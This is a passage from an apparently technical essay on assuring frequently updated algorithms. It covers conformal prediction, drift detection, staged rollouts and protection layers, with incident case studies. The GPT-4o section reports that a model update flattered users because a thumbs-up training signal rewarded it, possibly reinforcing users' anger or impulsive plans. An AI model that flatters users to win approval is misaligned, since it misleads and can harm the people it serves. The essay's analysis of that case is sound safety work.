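The range contains the true value with a probability of at least 90% for any model and any data distribution, provided only that the old and new orders are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. But the 90% is an average over all orders, so coverage could be 95% on calm days and 50% on wild ones. A miss can also fall any distance outside the range. Covering extremes requires a lot of data. For a miss rate of 1 in a million, the method gives an infinite range unless the broker has at least 999,999 past orders, nearly ten years' worth.

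*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to orders that are not exchangeable because the mix of inputs has changed. It weights each past error in proportion to w(x), the ratio of the input's probability in use to its probability in the old data. The new case also gets a share of the total weight, and the method treats its error as infinite. If that share is above 10% when the target is 90%, the range is infinite, which amounts to giving no answer.

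Weighted conformal prediction has the same guarantee as the ordinary version if w is known, any new input could have appeared in the old data, and the relation between inputs and results has not changed. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, over 5,000 random splits of the data. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after they shifted the inputs. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% when they used the true w and to 91.0% when they estimated w by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

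The estimate worked well there because the shift was simple and the data had only five input variables. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, warn that coverage can fall well below the target when the ratio has no upper limit or has to be learned. They cap the weights and raise the target slightly to compensate. The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past data the broker might have collected, so it can fail for the set the broker actually has. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, deals with this by aiming for higher coverage than required. The analysis uses a known upper limit on the ratio, which serves as W.

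### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, took a different approach that requires no knowledge of the shift. Their method widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. If α is the target miss rate, aₜ is the rate that the method currently aims for, and missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then

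aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where γ is a small step size. When aₜ falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and a miss is impossible. Whatever the data do, the share of misses over T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a 10% target, a₁ at 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After the broker's first week of 2,000 orders, the guarantee allows a miss rate between about 1% and 19%. After a year, the rate must be within 0.2 percentage points of 10%.

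This long-run average allows long runs of misses. Starting from aₜ = 10%, the method could miss 23 times in a row before the range became infinite. A forecaster could even achieve the same average by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time. For a target of 1 in a million, the broker would need about 1,900 years of orders before the guarantee ensured that the miss rate was within 1 in a million of the target.

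Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 shares. It stayed close to 90% coverage through the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed target failed badly on the American mortgage company Fannie Mae. But they measured coverage over two-year windows, so a month of very low coverage could go unnoticed.

Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, looked at much shorter periods, using nine datasets on wind, solar and hydroelectric power. Overall coverage was close to the 90% target, but on average only 61% of windows of 24 predictions reached it. This is weak evidence of bad stretches, because a window reaches 90% only if it has at most two misses, and a perfect method with independent misses would manage this just 56% of the time. Their simulation is better evidence. When they suddenly made the data noisier, the method missed 50 to 54 of the next 180 values, where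 18 would have been on target. Their modified version, which reacts more strongly to clusters of misses, missed about 26, but its ranges were wider.

Controlling the average too tightly also has a drawback when conditions are stable. Luck alone would typically put a perfect method's total misses about 97 away from the expected number after a year of orders, and about 970 away after a century. Adaptive conformal inference has to keep this difference below 181 forever, so it must sometimes distort its ranges to cancel out luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved that some distortion of this kind is unavoidable if a method must bring the average to its target faster than 1/√T. A looser requirement need not make coverage errors accumulate faster.

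The method also needs prompt feedback. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) predicted student intake at Vietnamese universities, where the admission rules changed in 2025. Ranges meant to cover 90% of cases covered 89.3% in 2024, the year used to set them, but 74.6% in 2025. Admissions happen once a year, so an adaptive method could have made its first correction only after the whole 2025 intake was over.

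### Twelve methods under real shifts

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of producing 95% ranges on seven engineering datasets. Each method was tested in familiar conditions, under a milder shift that overlapped with the training data, and under a hard shift. In five of the hard shifts, the inputs lay outside the training range, as when a model trained on a power plant's cooler hours had to predict its output in the hottest quarter. In the other two, the relation between inputs and results changed. One involved an unfamiliar type of engine fault, and the other used readings from a real air-quality sensor that researchers had calibrated before December and left running through the winter.

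| Method | Familiar conditions | Milder shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Conformal, width varies with input | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Conformal, based on a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 88% of cases answered |
| Five neural networks combined | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| NGBoost (decision trees) | 88% | 81% | 40% |

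Under the milder shift, most methods lost only a few percentage points of coverage on average, but coverage in the worst subgroup was typically another 5 to 10 points lower. Under the hard shifts, the 11 methods that always gave a range covered an average of 46% of cases when inputs were outside the training range and 81% when the relation between inputs and outputs had changed.

Predicting the heating needs of buildings shows why calibration could not help. The models were trained on buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25% and tested on buildings with 40%. Methods based on decision trees predicted about 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as at 25%, when the true average was 25.4. Conformal prediction then widened their ranges by an amount set using data where the predictions had been accurate, and coverage was below 5%. Gaussian processes, whose stated uncertainty grows with distance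 from the training data, did better, mostly because their ranges were very wide. On a ship-engine dataset, one setting gave ranges that covered every case but were twice as wide as the full spread of the data.

Weighted conformal prediction was the most reliable method because it gave no answer in 85% of hard-shift cases, and in 98% of those outside the training range. Giving no answer is sensible when the old data contain no relevant evidence. For the broker, it would mean passing the order to a human trader, which removes that order from the untested share e but may delay a client who urgently needs to trade. The few answers the method gave were not always safe. For concrete older than any in the training data, it answered about 3% of cases and covered only 67% of them.

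The broker could not have picked the best method in advance. Improvements from tuning on the old data carried over to familiar conditions and the milder shift, but were almost uncorrelated with improvements under the hard shifts (correlation 0.04).

### Detecting drift

A drift detector compares recent data with the test data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Such a test can guarantee a chosen rate of false alarms if the observations are independent. It can also have a known chance of detecting a shift of a given size after a given number of orders. The test does not bound the algorithm's failure probability before or after an alarm.

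A general-purpose detector can easily miss a dangerous change. When long exchange delays rise from one order in 100,000 to one in 500, the gap between the old and new distributions of delays is only about 0.002. With a week of 2,000 orders, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at the usual 5% level only if the gap is at least about 0.03. Unless ordinary delays lengthen too, the broker would need over four years of orders to notice the change. A detector that counts only delays of more than thirty seconds would do far better, but the broker would have to suspect already that such delays mattered. If this detector raises an alarm at the second such delay in a week, the algorithm will already have made duplicate purchases on two orders. With that threshold, the detector has a 91% chance of catching the change in the first week and almost never gives a false alarm.

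A large shift in inputs may also be harmless. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports three tasks in which the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap was the same, 0.86 out of a possible 1. The model's accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points in one task and rose by 13.1 and 63.4 in the other two. In the air-quality data that Lawal and colleagues used, a check on input ranges would have found little wrong, because no more than 1.6% of winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input. Yet the Gaussian process covered only 69% to 74% of results from December to March. Detecting a concept shift generally requires comparing predictions with actual results, so the broker learns of it only after some orders have gone badly.

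### What stress tests can add

Stress tests can show how an algorithm behaves in conditions missing from the historical data, because the broker can construct a scenario that has never happened, such as one in which prices halve in ten minutes while the exchange stops confirming orders. If Monday's version buys ten times too many shares in that scenario, the broker has found a fault worth fixing and doesn't need to know how likely the scenario is.

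A pass is harder to interpret. Two hundred passes out of two hundred do not mean that the pfd is below 1 in 67, as the 3/p rule would suggest, because the scenarios are not a random sample of orders. To get a probability, the broker needs a model of how often each type of scenario occurs:

probability of extreme behaviour = sum over scenario types of P(type) × P(extreme behaviour | type) + the contribution of everything else.

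Suppose the broker judges that half of the untested share in the earlier example, or 1 order in 2,000, consists of crashes like those in its simulator. It draws 300 such crashes at random and the version passes them all, so P(extreme behaviour | crash) is below 1% with 95% confidence. The overall bound improves from 1 in 950 to about 1 in 1,800. Nearly all of the remaining bound comes from the other half of the untested share, the conditions that nobody thought to simulate. The improvement depends on simulated traders behaving like real ones and on the broker's estimate of the crash share, which the tests cannot confirm.

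Like a reused holdout, a fixed set of scenarios becomes less informative over time. In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) argue that the tests for an adaptive system must also adapt. They propose "scenario coevolution", in which the test suite and the system develop in competition. This should find more faults than a fixed list. But searching for failures produces a sample even less like ordinary use, so the broker cannot use it to estimate a failure rate. A falling number of failures may mean either that the algorithm has improved or that the search has stopped producing new kinds of test.

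## Staged rollout

A new version eventually has to act in the real market, however good the replay or simulation. In a staged rollout, the developers give it a small share of real use and increase that share as long as the results stay acceptable. The broker might send 1% of parent orders to the new version on Monday, 10% on Tuesday and all of them from Wednesday.

Besides these exposure steps, the broker needs a comparison group, a stopping rule and a way to roll back. The comparison group is the set of orders that last week's version still handles. If orders are assigned to the two versions at random, a bad day in the market affects both groups alike, and the difference between them reflects the new version. The stopping rule states in advance which results end the rollout, such as a single purchase that exceeds the client's order. Rolling back returns all orders to the old version, which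 prevents further harm but does not undo trades the new version has already made.

A comparison group can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If last week's version also duplicates orders when the exchange is slow, duplicates will be equally common in both groups. The stopping rule for extreme behaviour therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

Unlike a backtest, a staged rollout has real consequences for clients and other traders. An A/B test also splits real users at random between two versions, but it is usually used to find which performs better on average. It often gives each version half the users and runs for a fixed time. A staged rollout is meant to limit harm, so it starts with a much smaller share of users and may end after one bad result.

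### Tests that stay valid however often developers look

Developers check the results of a rollout repeatedly so they can stop a bad one early, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if developers run it once, on an amount of data they fixed in advance. If they repeat it after each of ten equal batches of data, they will get at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. With a hundred batches, this rises to about 37%.

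Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe this problem at Netflix. Its developers ran canary tests (a first stage with a small group of real users) and repeated statistical tests that were designed to be used once. This caused false alarms, which led people to look for faults that did not exist.

The solution was a sequential test, which limits the total chance of a false alarm over all the times anyone looks. It draws a band around each version's measured distribution, wide enough to contain the true distribution at every moment with a chosen probability. One way to do this is to shrink the error allowance with each observation, as the broker could do with each update. Netflix used a tighter formula. If α is the permitted chance of error, the band extends this far on either side of the measured distribution:

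for a single look: √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

for every look: 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n).

With α at 5% and 2,000 orders, the margin of error is 3.0 percentage points for a single check and 6.1 for continuous checking. Continuous checking therefore needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

Netflix's test raises an alarm as soon as the two versions' bands fail to overlap at some point. It approves the new version once, with the chosen confidence, any difference between the distributions is below a tolerance the developers set.

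The researchers compared whole distributions because averages can hide very bad results. For example, Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged while making very long delays more common, which Netflix's engineers consider unacceptable even when rare. In one canary test, the new version increased the delay, and the sequential test detected this at the 1% level after about 65 seconds. The median had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another canary test, a bug stopped films from starting on several kinds of device, and the sequential test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The older single-use tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

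These times are impressive, but both faults affected a large share of users. Even a single-look test needs about 480,000 observations of each version to conclude with 99% confidence that two distributions differ by at most 1 percentage point. A difference that small could still include an extreme event in 1 of every 100 requests, which is 1,000 times the allowed rate if the limit is 1 in 100,000.

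For rare events, it is better to count the events themselves. If an event should never happen, the broker can stop at the first one. As long as the broker fixes the number of orders in advance, checking more often does not change the chance that an unacceptable version passes the stage.

Other errors happen occasionally under any version, so testers need to compare their rates between versions. Lindon and colleagues warn that rare errors take longer to compare, and that usage may change during a long test. They suggest comparing each version's share of all errors instead. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops this approach for canary tests. If the new version handles 1% of requests and is no worse than the old one, each error has at most a 1% chance of coming from it, regardless of traffic. The chance that the next three errors all come from it is then at most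 one in a million.

### What a stage can detect

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and gives 1% of them to a new version. If the version behaves extremely on one request in 100,000, the chance of at least one such event in a stage is

1 − (1 − p)^(s × N × t),

where p is the failure rate, s the share of requests, N the number of requests per day and t the length of the stage in days. By the 3/p rule, a 95% chance of seeing the event once requires 300,000 requests, or 30 days.

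| Share of requests | Requests per day | Days for a 95% chance of one event | Chance of an event in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 300 | 7% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 30 | 50% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | almost 100% |

A developer that releases weekly and keeps each version at 1% for the whole week would miss the fault about half the time. If it then released the version to everyone, about ten extreme events would occur each day.

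The broker is far worse off, because 1% of its orders is only 20 a week. A week-long stage of that size has a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects at least one order in seven, but only about a 0.02% chance of catching one that affects one order in 100,000. Even a week with every order on the new version has only a 2% chance of catching the rarer fault.

These figures also show that a small first stage reduces the number of failures between the first one and the rollback. If a fault is rare and occurs at random, the first failure harms somebody whatever the size of the stage. If the rollback comes a day later, a fault rate of 1 in 100,000 leads to another 0.1 expected failures at 1% exposure and another 10 at full exposure. If every request fails, the numbers are 10,000 and a million. The small stage cuts these later failures by a factor of 100 in both cases, but it prevents far more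 of them when the fault is common.

### Choosing the size of the next step

Teams can calculate the size of each rollout step from a limit on harm, rather than choosing steps such as 1%, 10% and 50% by habit, as many do. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) gives the example of a company that wants to avoid losing trips from more than 1,000 users. At each stage, the method estimates how many trips are being lost because of the new feature and picks the largest next group that keeps the risk of exceeding the limit below a set level. If the feature could plausibly lose a trip from 2% of the users who get it, the next group could have at most 50,000 users. The method stops at 50% exposure, and a separate calculation determines when to go straight to 100%.

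*Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) sets a budget for the whole rollout. If R is the total effect of the new version on the users who receive it, B the largest acceptable loss (a negative number) and δ a permitted probability, the size of each stage must ensure that

P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ.

It calls this a constraint on the "risk of ruin". Either method could help the broker limit its losses from a version that is slightly worse on every order. Neither is likely to help with a loss of 100,000 that happens once in a million orders, because that loss will almost certainly be missing from the early results that determine the next step. The broker could instead assume that every order will lose as much as possible. If it can guarantee that no order loses more than 100,000, and is willing to lose 500,000, the first stage can have five orders.

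### Confidence bootstrapping

Operators usually take a mishap-free early stage as a reason to expand, but it isn't obvious how much expansion it justifies. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how much future operation the operator of an autonomous vehicle fleet can expect, with the required confidence, to complete without a mishap, rather than estimating a failure rate. They call this amount the confidence horizon.

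Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the broker is 92% confident before the rollout that a version has no fault that could cause extreme behaviour, and assumes nothing about how bad the fault would be if there is one. If the version has run cleanly for some time, the confidence that it will run cleanly for k times as long again is

(0.92 + 0.08 × s^(1 + k)) / (0.92 + 0.08 × s),

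where s is the probability that a faulty version would have survived the past period. A version with a frequent fault would probably have failed already, and one with an extremely rare fault will probably not fail soon. The most pessimistic case lies in between. When k is 5, it is at s = 0.69, and the formula gives 95%.

With 10,000 clean orders, this means a fault that occurs about once in 27,000 orders. The clean record reduces the probability that the version is faulty from 8% to 5.7%. A faulty version has about an 84% chance of failing in the next 50,000 orders, so the overall chance of a failure in those orders is just under 5%. A clean run therefore supports 95% confidence that a further run about five times as long will also be clean.

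The broker could use this to plan the exposure steps. If all stages last equally long and the first handles 1% of orders, the second can handle 5%. Those two stages total 6, which allows 30% in the third stage and 100% in the fourth. The total chance of a mishap is at most 8%, however long the algorithm runs, because the broker is 92% confident that it has no fault.

Calendar time is less generous if the fleet is growing. Suppose vehicles enter service at a constant rate from the start. The total distance they have driven after time t is proportional to t². If h is the confidence horizon in calendar time, then

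(t + h)² = 6t², so h = (√6 − 1)t = 1.45t.

After a year without a mishap, the manufacturer can be 95% confident of avoiding one for roughly another 17 months, compared with five years if the fleet had stayed the same size. The production rate does not affect this period if it is constant, but a sudden increase shortens it. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years, and then ten more enter service every month. The new vehicles cut the period from ten years to ten months. Starting with three new vehicles a month for the first year would have kept it above 15 months.

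The required prior confidence rises with the amount of future operation:

| Future operation, as a multiple of the past | Calendar time for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of the past | Prior confidence needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 93% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% |

Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the prior. The calculation depends only on the ratio of future to past operation, so 20 clean orders would support 95% confidence in the next 100, just as 10,000 support it for the next 50,000. The first stage has no operating record, so the broker has to accept it at 92% confidence.

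Bishop and colleagues think such a prior may be plausible for a simple, well-verified safety monitor in a mine or factory, but not for the main control functions of a vehicle that relies on machine learning. An assessor can replace "no fault" with "a pfd below some small value", but that value then limits how good the predictions can become. If the value is 1 in 10,000, confidence in a clean week of 2,000 orders can never exceed 82%. A single mishap also removes all confidence, since it proves the version was not fault-free. That is reasonable early on, when a good vehicle should have no accidents, but the method becomes unsuitable once the fleet is so large that it will have some accidents even if the vehicles are good.

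The model assumes a constant failure probability, so strictly the record restarts from zero with each update. Bishop and colleagues allow the old record to count if the developers can convincingly show that the change did not reduce safety, but this raises all the difficulties of carrying evidence over from a previous version. If each stage lasted a week, the broker's plan of 1%, 5%, 30% and 100% would outlast the version. If each stage lasted a day, the plan would reach all orders on Thursday, but the version would be replaced long before its five-to-one horizon was of any use. A fresh 92% prior every Monday also implies about four faulty versions a year.

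The horizon also applies only to the same mix of conditions. Popov (2025) points out in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* that some vehicles may drive mostly on quiet roads and others in heavy city traffic, so a good fleet average can hide an unacceptable risk to the passengers of certain vehicles. Popov proposes pooling the fleet's data to estimate the accident rate in each condition, then combining these rates with each vehicle's mix of conditions. A rollout that starts with staff or volunteers has the same weakness if those people use the product differently from everyone else.

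### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a large American broker whose order router split larger "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. In one morning, the router lost Knight over $460 million. The SEC, the US markets regulator, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a trading programme for retail investors. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the code for it in stages, on a few of the router's eight servers each day. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which was still present on the missed server. Power Peg originally stopped when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 disconnected it from the count of shares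 bought, and Knight did not retest it.

The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, the defective code turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades for 397 million shares.

Knight had installed the code in stages, but no server received orders that used the switch until 1 August. The quiet days before then therefore provided no evidence about how the servers would handle such orders. In a real first stage, Knight would have sent a few of them through each server and compared the shares traded with the shares ordered.

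From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Hardly anyone read them, and staff did not act on them before trading opened at 9:30. Staff later attempted a rollback by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made matters worse because the old version was safe only while nobody used the switch, so the rollback activated Power Peg on those servers too.

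### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. It sends customers two kinds of update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the software itself went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the patterns the software looks for had no such stages, because they needed to reach customers quickly. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data rather than code.

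At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a pattern update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. A type of pattern introduced in February had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests did not reveal the mismatch because every test pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the software never needed the missing value. The same was true of four patterns released between March and April, which worked as expected. One of the patterns released in July required a specific value in that field. When the software looked for the missing value, it read beyond the end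 of its data and the computer crashed.

CrowdStrike had no canary stage for pattern updates. Testing on even a small group of computers would almost certainly have revealed the crash within minutes, because it came at the next routine message between programs. CrowdStrike had relied partly on the success of earlier releases, but none of them had used the faulty field. It has since added a canary stage, followed by releases to progressively larger groups with a wait after each expansion. Customers can also choose when and where to install pattern updates.

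### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, it tested the model on a small number of users in an A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that these users seemed to like the model and that automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report flattery, and no evaluation before release measured it.

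OpenAI gave the favourable A/B test results more weight than the testers' unease, and it now considers this the wrong decision. The test measured things like thumbs-up ratings and which answers users preferred. People may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them, so flattery could register as an improvement. OpenAI thinks a training signal based on the same kind of rating helped cause the problem.

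The rollout began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI then monitored the results for two days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Holding the rollout at 1% of users for two days would have exposed far fewer people, but it would have helped only if someone had been checking for flattery. The rollback could not undo the effects of earlier conversations, in which the model may have reinforced users' doubts, anger or impulsive plans.

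OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the A/B results are good.

### Claude Code, spring 2026

A more recent case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three separate changes, all resolved by 20 April 2026. The changes affected the software around the model, and Anthropic confirmed that the service other developers use to access its models was unaffected.

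On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster, according to a description quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The deletion should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A canary test lasting less than an hour could not have revealed the bug, because no session in it would have been idle for long enough. According to the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic's promises afterwards included gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make the model less capable. During a soak period, a change stays at one stage for a while.

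### When gradual exposure fails to limit harm

Gradual exposure works well for a fault like CrowdStrike's, which was common and immediately visible, but less well when harm takes time to appear. Suppose the service with a million daily requests moves from 1% to 5%, 30% and 100% on successive days, and one request in 10,000 causes harm that nobody notices for three days. By the time anyone notices the first day's harm, the version has handled 360,000 requests and harmed about 36 people. Each stage therefore has to last longer than the delay, which the developers may not know. Automation can lengthen the delay. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Claude Code user who said that drops in quality are obvious in conversation, but in automated work are "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

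A fault may also stay rare throughout the rollout and become common later. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that sent some requests to the wrong kind of server from 5 August 2025. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, and neither Anthropic's canary groups nor its evaluations caught it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 29 August, weeks after the bug had passed through its own rollout, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers sent more of them to the wrong ones. The change looked harmless by itself, but two days later 16% of requests were affected in the worst hour.

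Some harm occurs only at scale, such as the feedback between selling and trading volume in the Flash Crash. Suppose the algorithm would sell 10% of the previous minute's volume at full exposure, and other traders resell nine contracts for each one it sells. At 1% exposure, it sells 0.1%, and total volume rises by only about 1%. At 50% exposure, volume settles at twice its ordinary level, which is unusual but stable. At 100% exposure, volume grows without limit. A rollout that goes from 50% to 100% in one step would give little warning of this. The comparison group would not help either, because both versions trade in the same market and would suffer the same crash.

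A staged rollout detects a fault by letting it happen. If one extreme event would bankrupt the broker, a first stage with a 50% chance of revealing the fault also has a 50% chance of bankrupting the broker. A smaller stage lowers both chances equally. Staging helps only if milder failures tend to come first and somebody recognises them, or if something else limits what a single order can do. Otherwise the decision whether to release a version has to be made before anyone uses it. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model at all because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

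## Limits enforced outside the algorithm

If a single extreme event would bankrupt a broker, the broker has to prevent even the first one. It can use a protection layer, a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks or stops the algorithm when it crosses a limit. The developers can rewrite the algorithm every week while the layer stays the same for years, so the broker can focus its most demanding assurance work on the layer.

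Nuclear engineers have enforced limits this way since the first reactor. Bloomfield and Wetherilt describe how Enrico Fermi stationed one man to cut a rope that held a rod above the core, and three others with buckets of cadmium sulphate, which absorbs neutrons. A modern protection system measures 20 to 30 quantities. Engineers work out the boundary beyond which the plant could suffer damage, then draw a simpler, more cautious boundary inside it, called the protection envelope. The system shuts the reactor down at the envelope, and the gap between the two boundaries allows for measurement errors. Engineers need detailed knowledge of the plant to find the envelope, but the system can enforce it mostly by comparing numbers.

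### Limits on orders, firms and markets

In trading, the simplest limits apply to each order before it leaves the firm. A size limit blocks orders above a certain number of shares or a certain value, and a price limit blocks orders too far from a reference price. A kill switch cancels all of an algorithm's open orders and blocks new ones. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Exchanges add their own limits on prices and on the number of messages a firm can send.

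How well a price limit works depends heavily on its reference price. If each purchase may be up to 3% above the last trade, 24 purchases in a row can double the price without breaking the limit, because 1.03^24 is about 2.03. A limit of 3% above the morning's opening price would prevent such a rise, but it would also block sensible orders on a day when good news raises the price by 5%.

Circuit breakers pause a whole market. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close pauses share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A fall of 20% stops trading for the rest of the day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020.

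In 2012, Bloomfield and Wetherilt found the research on trading halts and price limits largely inconclusive. Supporters thought a pause gave traders time to work out how much they stood to lose. Critics thought an approaching limit could act as a magnet, drawing prices towards it. A halt at one exchange can also send orders to another and disturb prices there.

### A blocked purchase, step by step

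Suppose the broker's layer keeps two counts for each parent order: the shares bought so far, and the open shares, which are those in child orders whose outcome is still unknown. It accepts a new child order only if

bought + open + new ≤ shares the client ordered.

The pension fund has ordered 400,000 shares. The algorithm has bought 392,000 when the exchange becomes overloaded.

1. The algorithm sends a child order for 5,000 shares. The total would be 397,000, so the layer lets it through and counts the 5,000 as open.
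2. Thirty seconds pass without a confirmation, and the duplicate-order fault makes the algorithm send the order again.
3. The layer adds 392,000, 5,000 and 5,000. The total of 402,000 is over the limit, so it rejects the second order.
4. The layer stops accepting child orders for this client and asks the exchange to cancel the open one.
5. The exchange replies that it had already filled the first 5,000. A human trader buys the remaining 3,000.

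A short proof shows that the client can never receive more shares than the limit. The sum of open and bought shares starts at zero, and a new order can raise it only as far as the limit. When the exchange fills an order, shares move from "open" to "bought" and the sum stays the same. A confirmed cancellation lowers the sum. The sum therefore never exceeds the limit, so the number bought, which is part of it, can't either.

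The proof holds for any algorithm, including one that learns in use. It assumes that every order passes through the layer, that the exchange never fills an order twice, and that the counts survive a restart. The broker can ensure the first by giving only the layer the login for the exchange. The proof also assumes that the layer has the right limit. If someone mistypes the client's order as 4,000,000 shares, the layer will enforce that number as the limit.

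The layer limits the total but not the pace, so a duplicate order earlier in the day would have passed. The client would have received its 400,000 shares sooner than planned, perhaps at worse prices.

### Handing over to a simple controller

Blocking works for a purchase, but an aircraft or a moving car needs some control at every moment. For such systems, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex pattern in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers work out the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The complex controller runs until its next action could take the system outside that region, and then the monitor switches to the simple one.

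Salako and Muhammad describe a similar design for an autonomous vehicle. A "doer" proposes each movement, a "checker" approves or rejects it, and a "fallback" can bring the vehicle to a state of minimal risk. Suppose the fallback only brakes. If the vehicle travels at speed v, brakes at a rate a, and takes a time t to start braking after the check, its stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a).

At 15 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres. The checker must hand over before a stationary obstacle is closer than that. Waiting until 15 metres would be too late, even if the checker could then predict a collision with certainty. The engineers need to verify the brakes, the calculation and the sensors, but not how the doer plans its route.

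The broker could use a rule that buys the same number of shares every minute, within the price and total limits. This rule would get worse prices than the main algorithm but need very little code.

### Failures to act and needless activations

A trading firm's protection layer, like a reactor's protection system, needs separate targets for failing to act when needed and for activating needlessly. Bloomfield and Wetherilt found no formal way to state either target for market controls.

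Reducing missed emergencies often increases needless shutdowns, and vice versa. Many reactors have four identical channels and shut down when any two of them signal an emergency. Suppose each channel independently has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real emergency, and a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm in a given period. The system misses an emergency only if at least three channels do, which has a probability of about 1 in 250,000. It shuts down needlessly if at least two give false alarms, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,700. If one channel were enough to shut the reactor down, the probability of missing an emergency would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the probability of a needless shutdown would rise to about 1 in 25. These figures apply to random hardware faults. Requiring two channels to agree doesn't protect against a software fault shared by all four, so designers add a second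 system of a different kind.

The choice of limit can itself cause a failure, as in an incident described in Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, because it had stalled. As its designers had specified, the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

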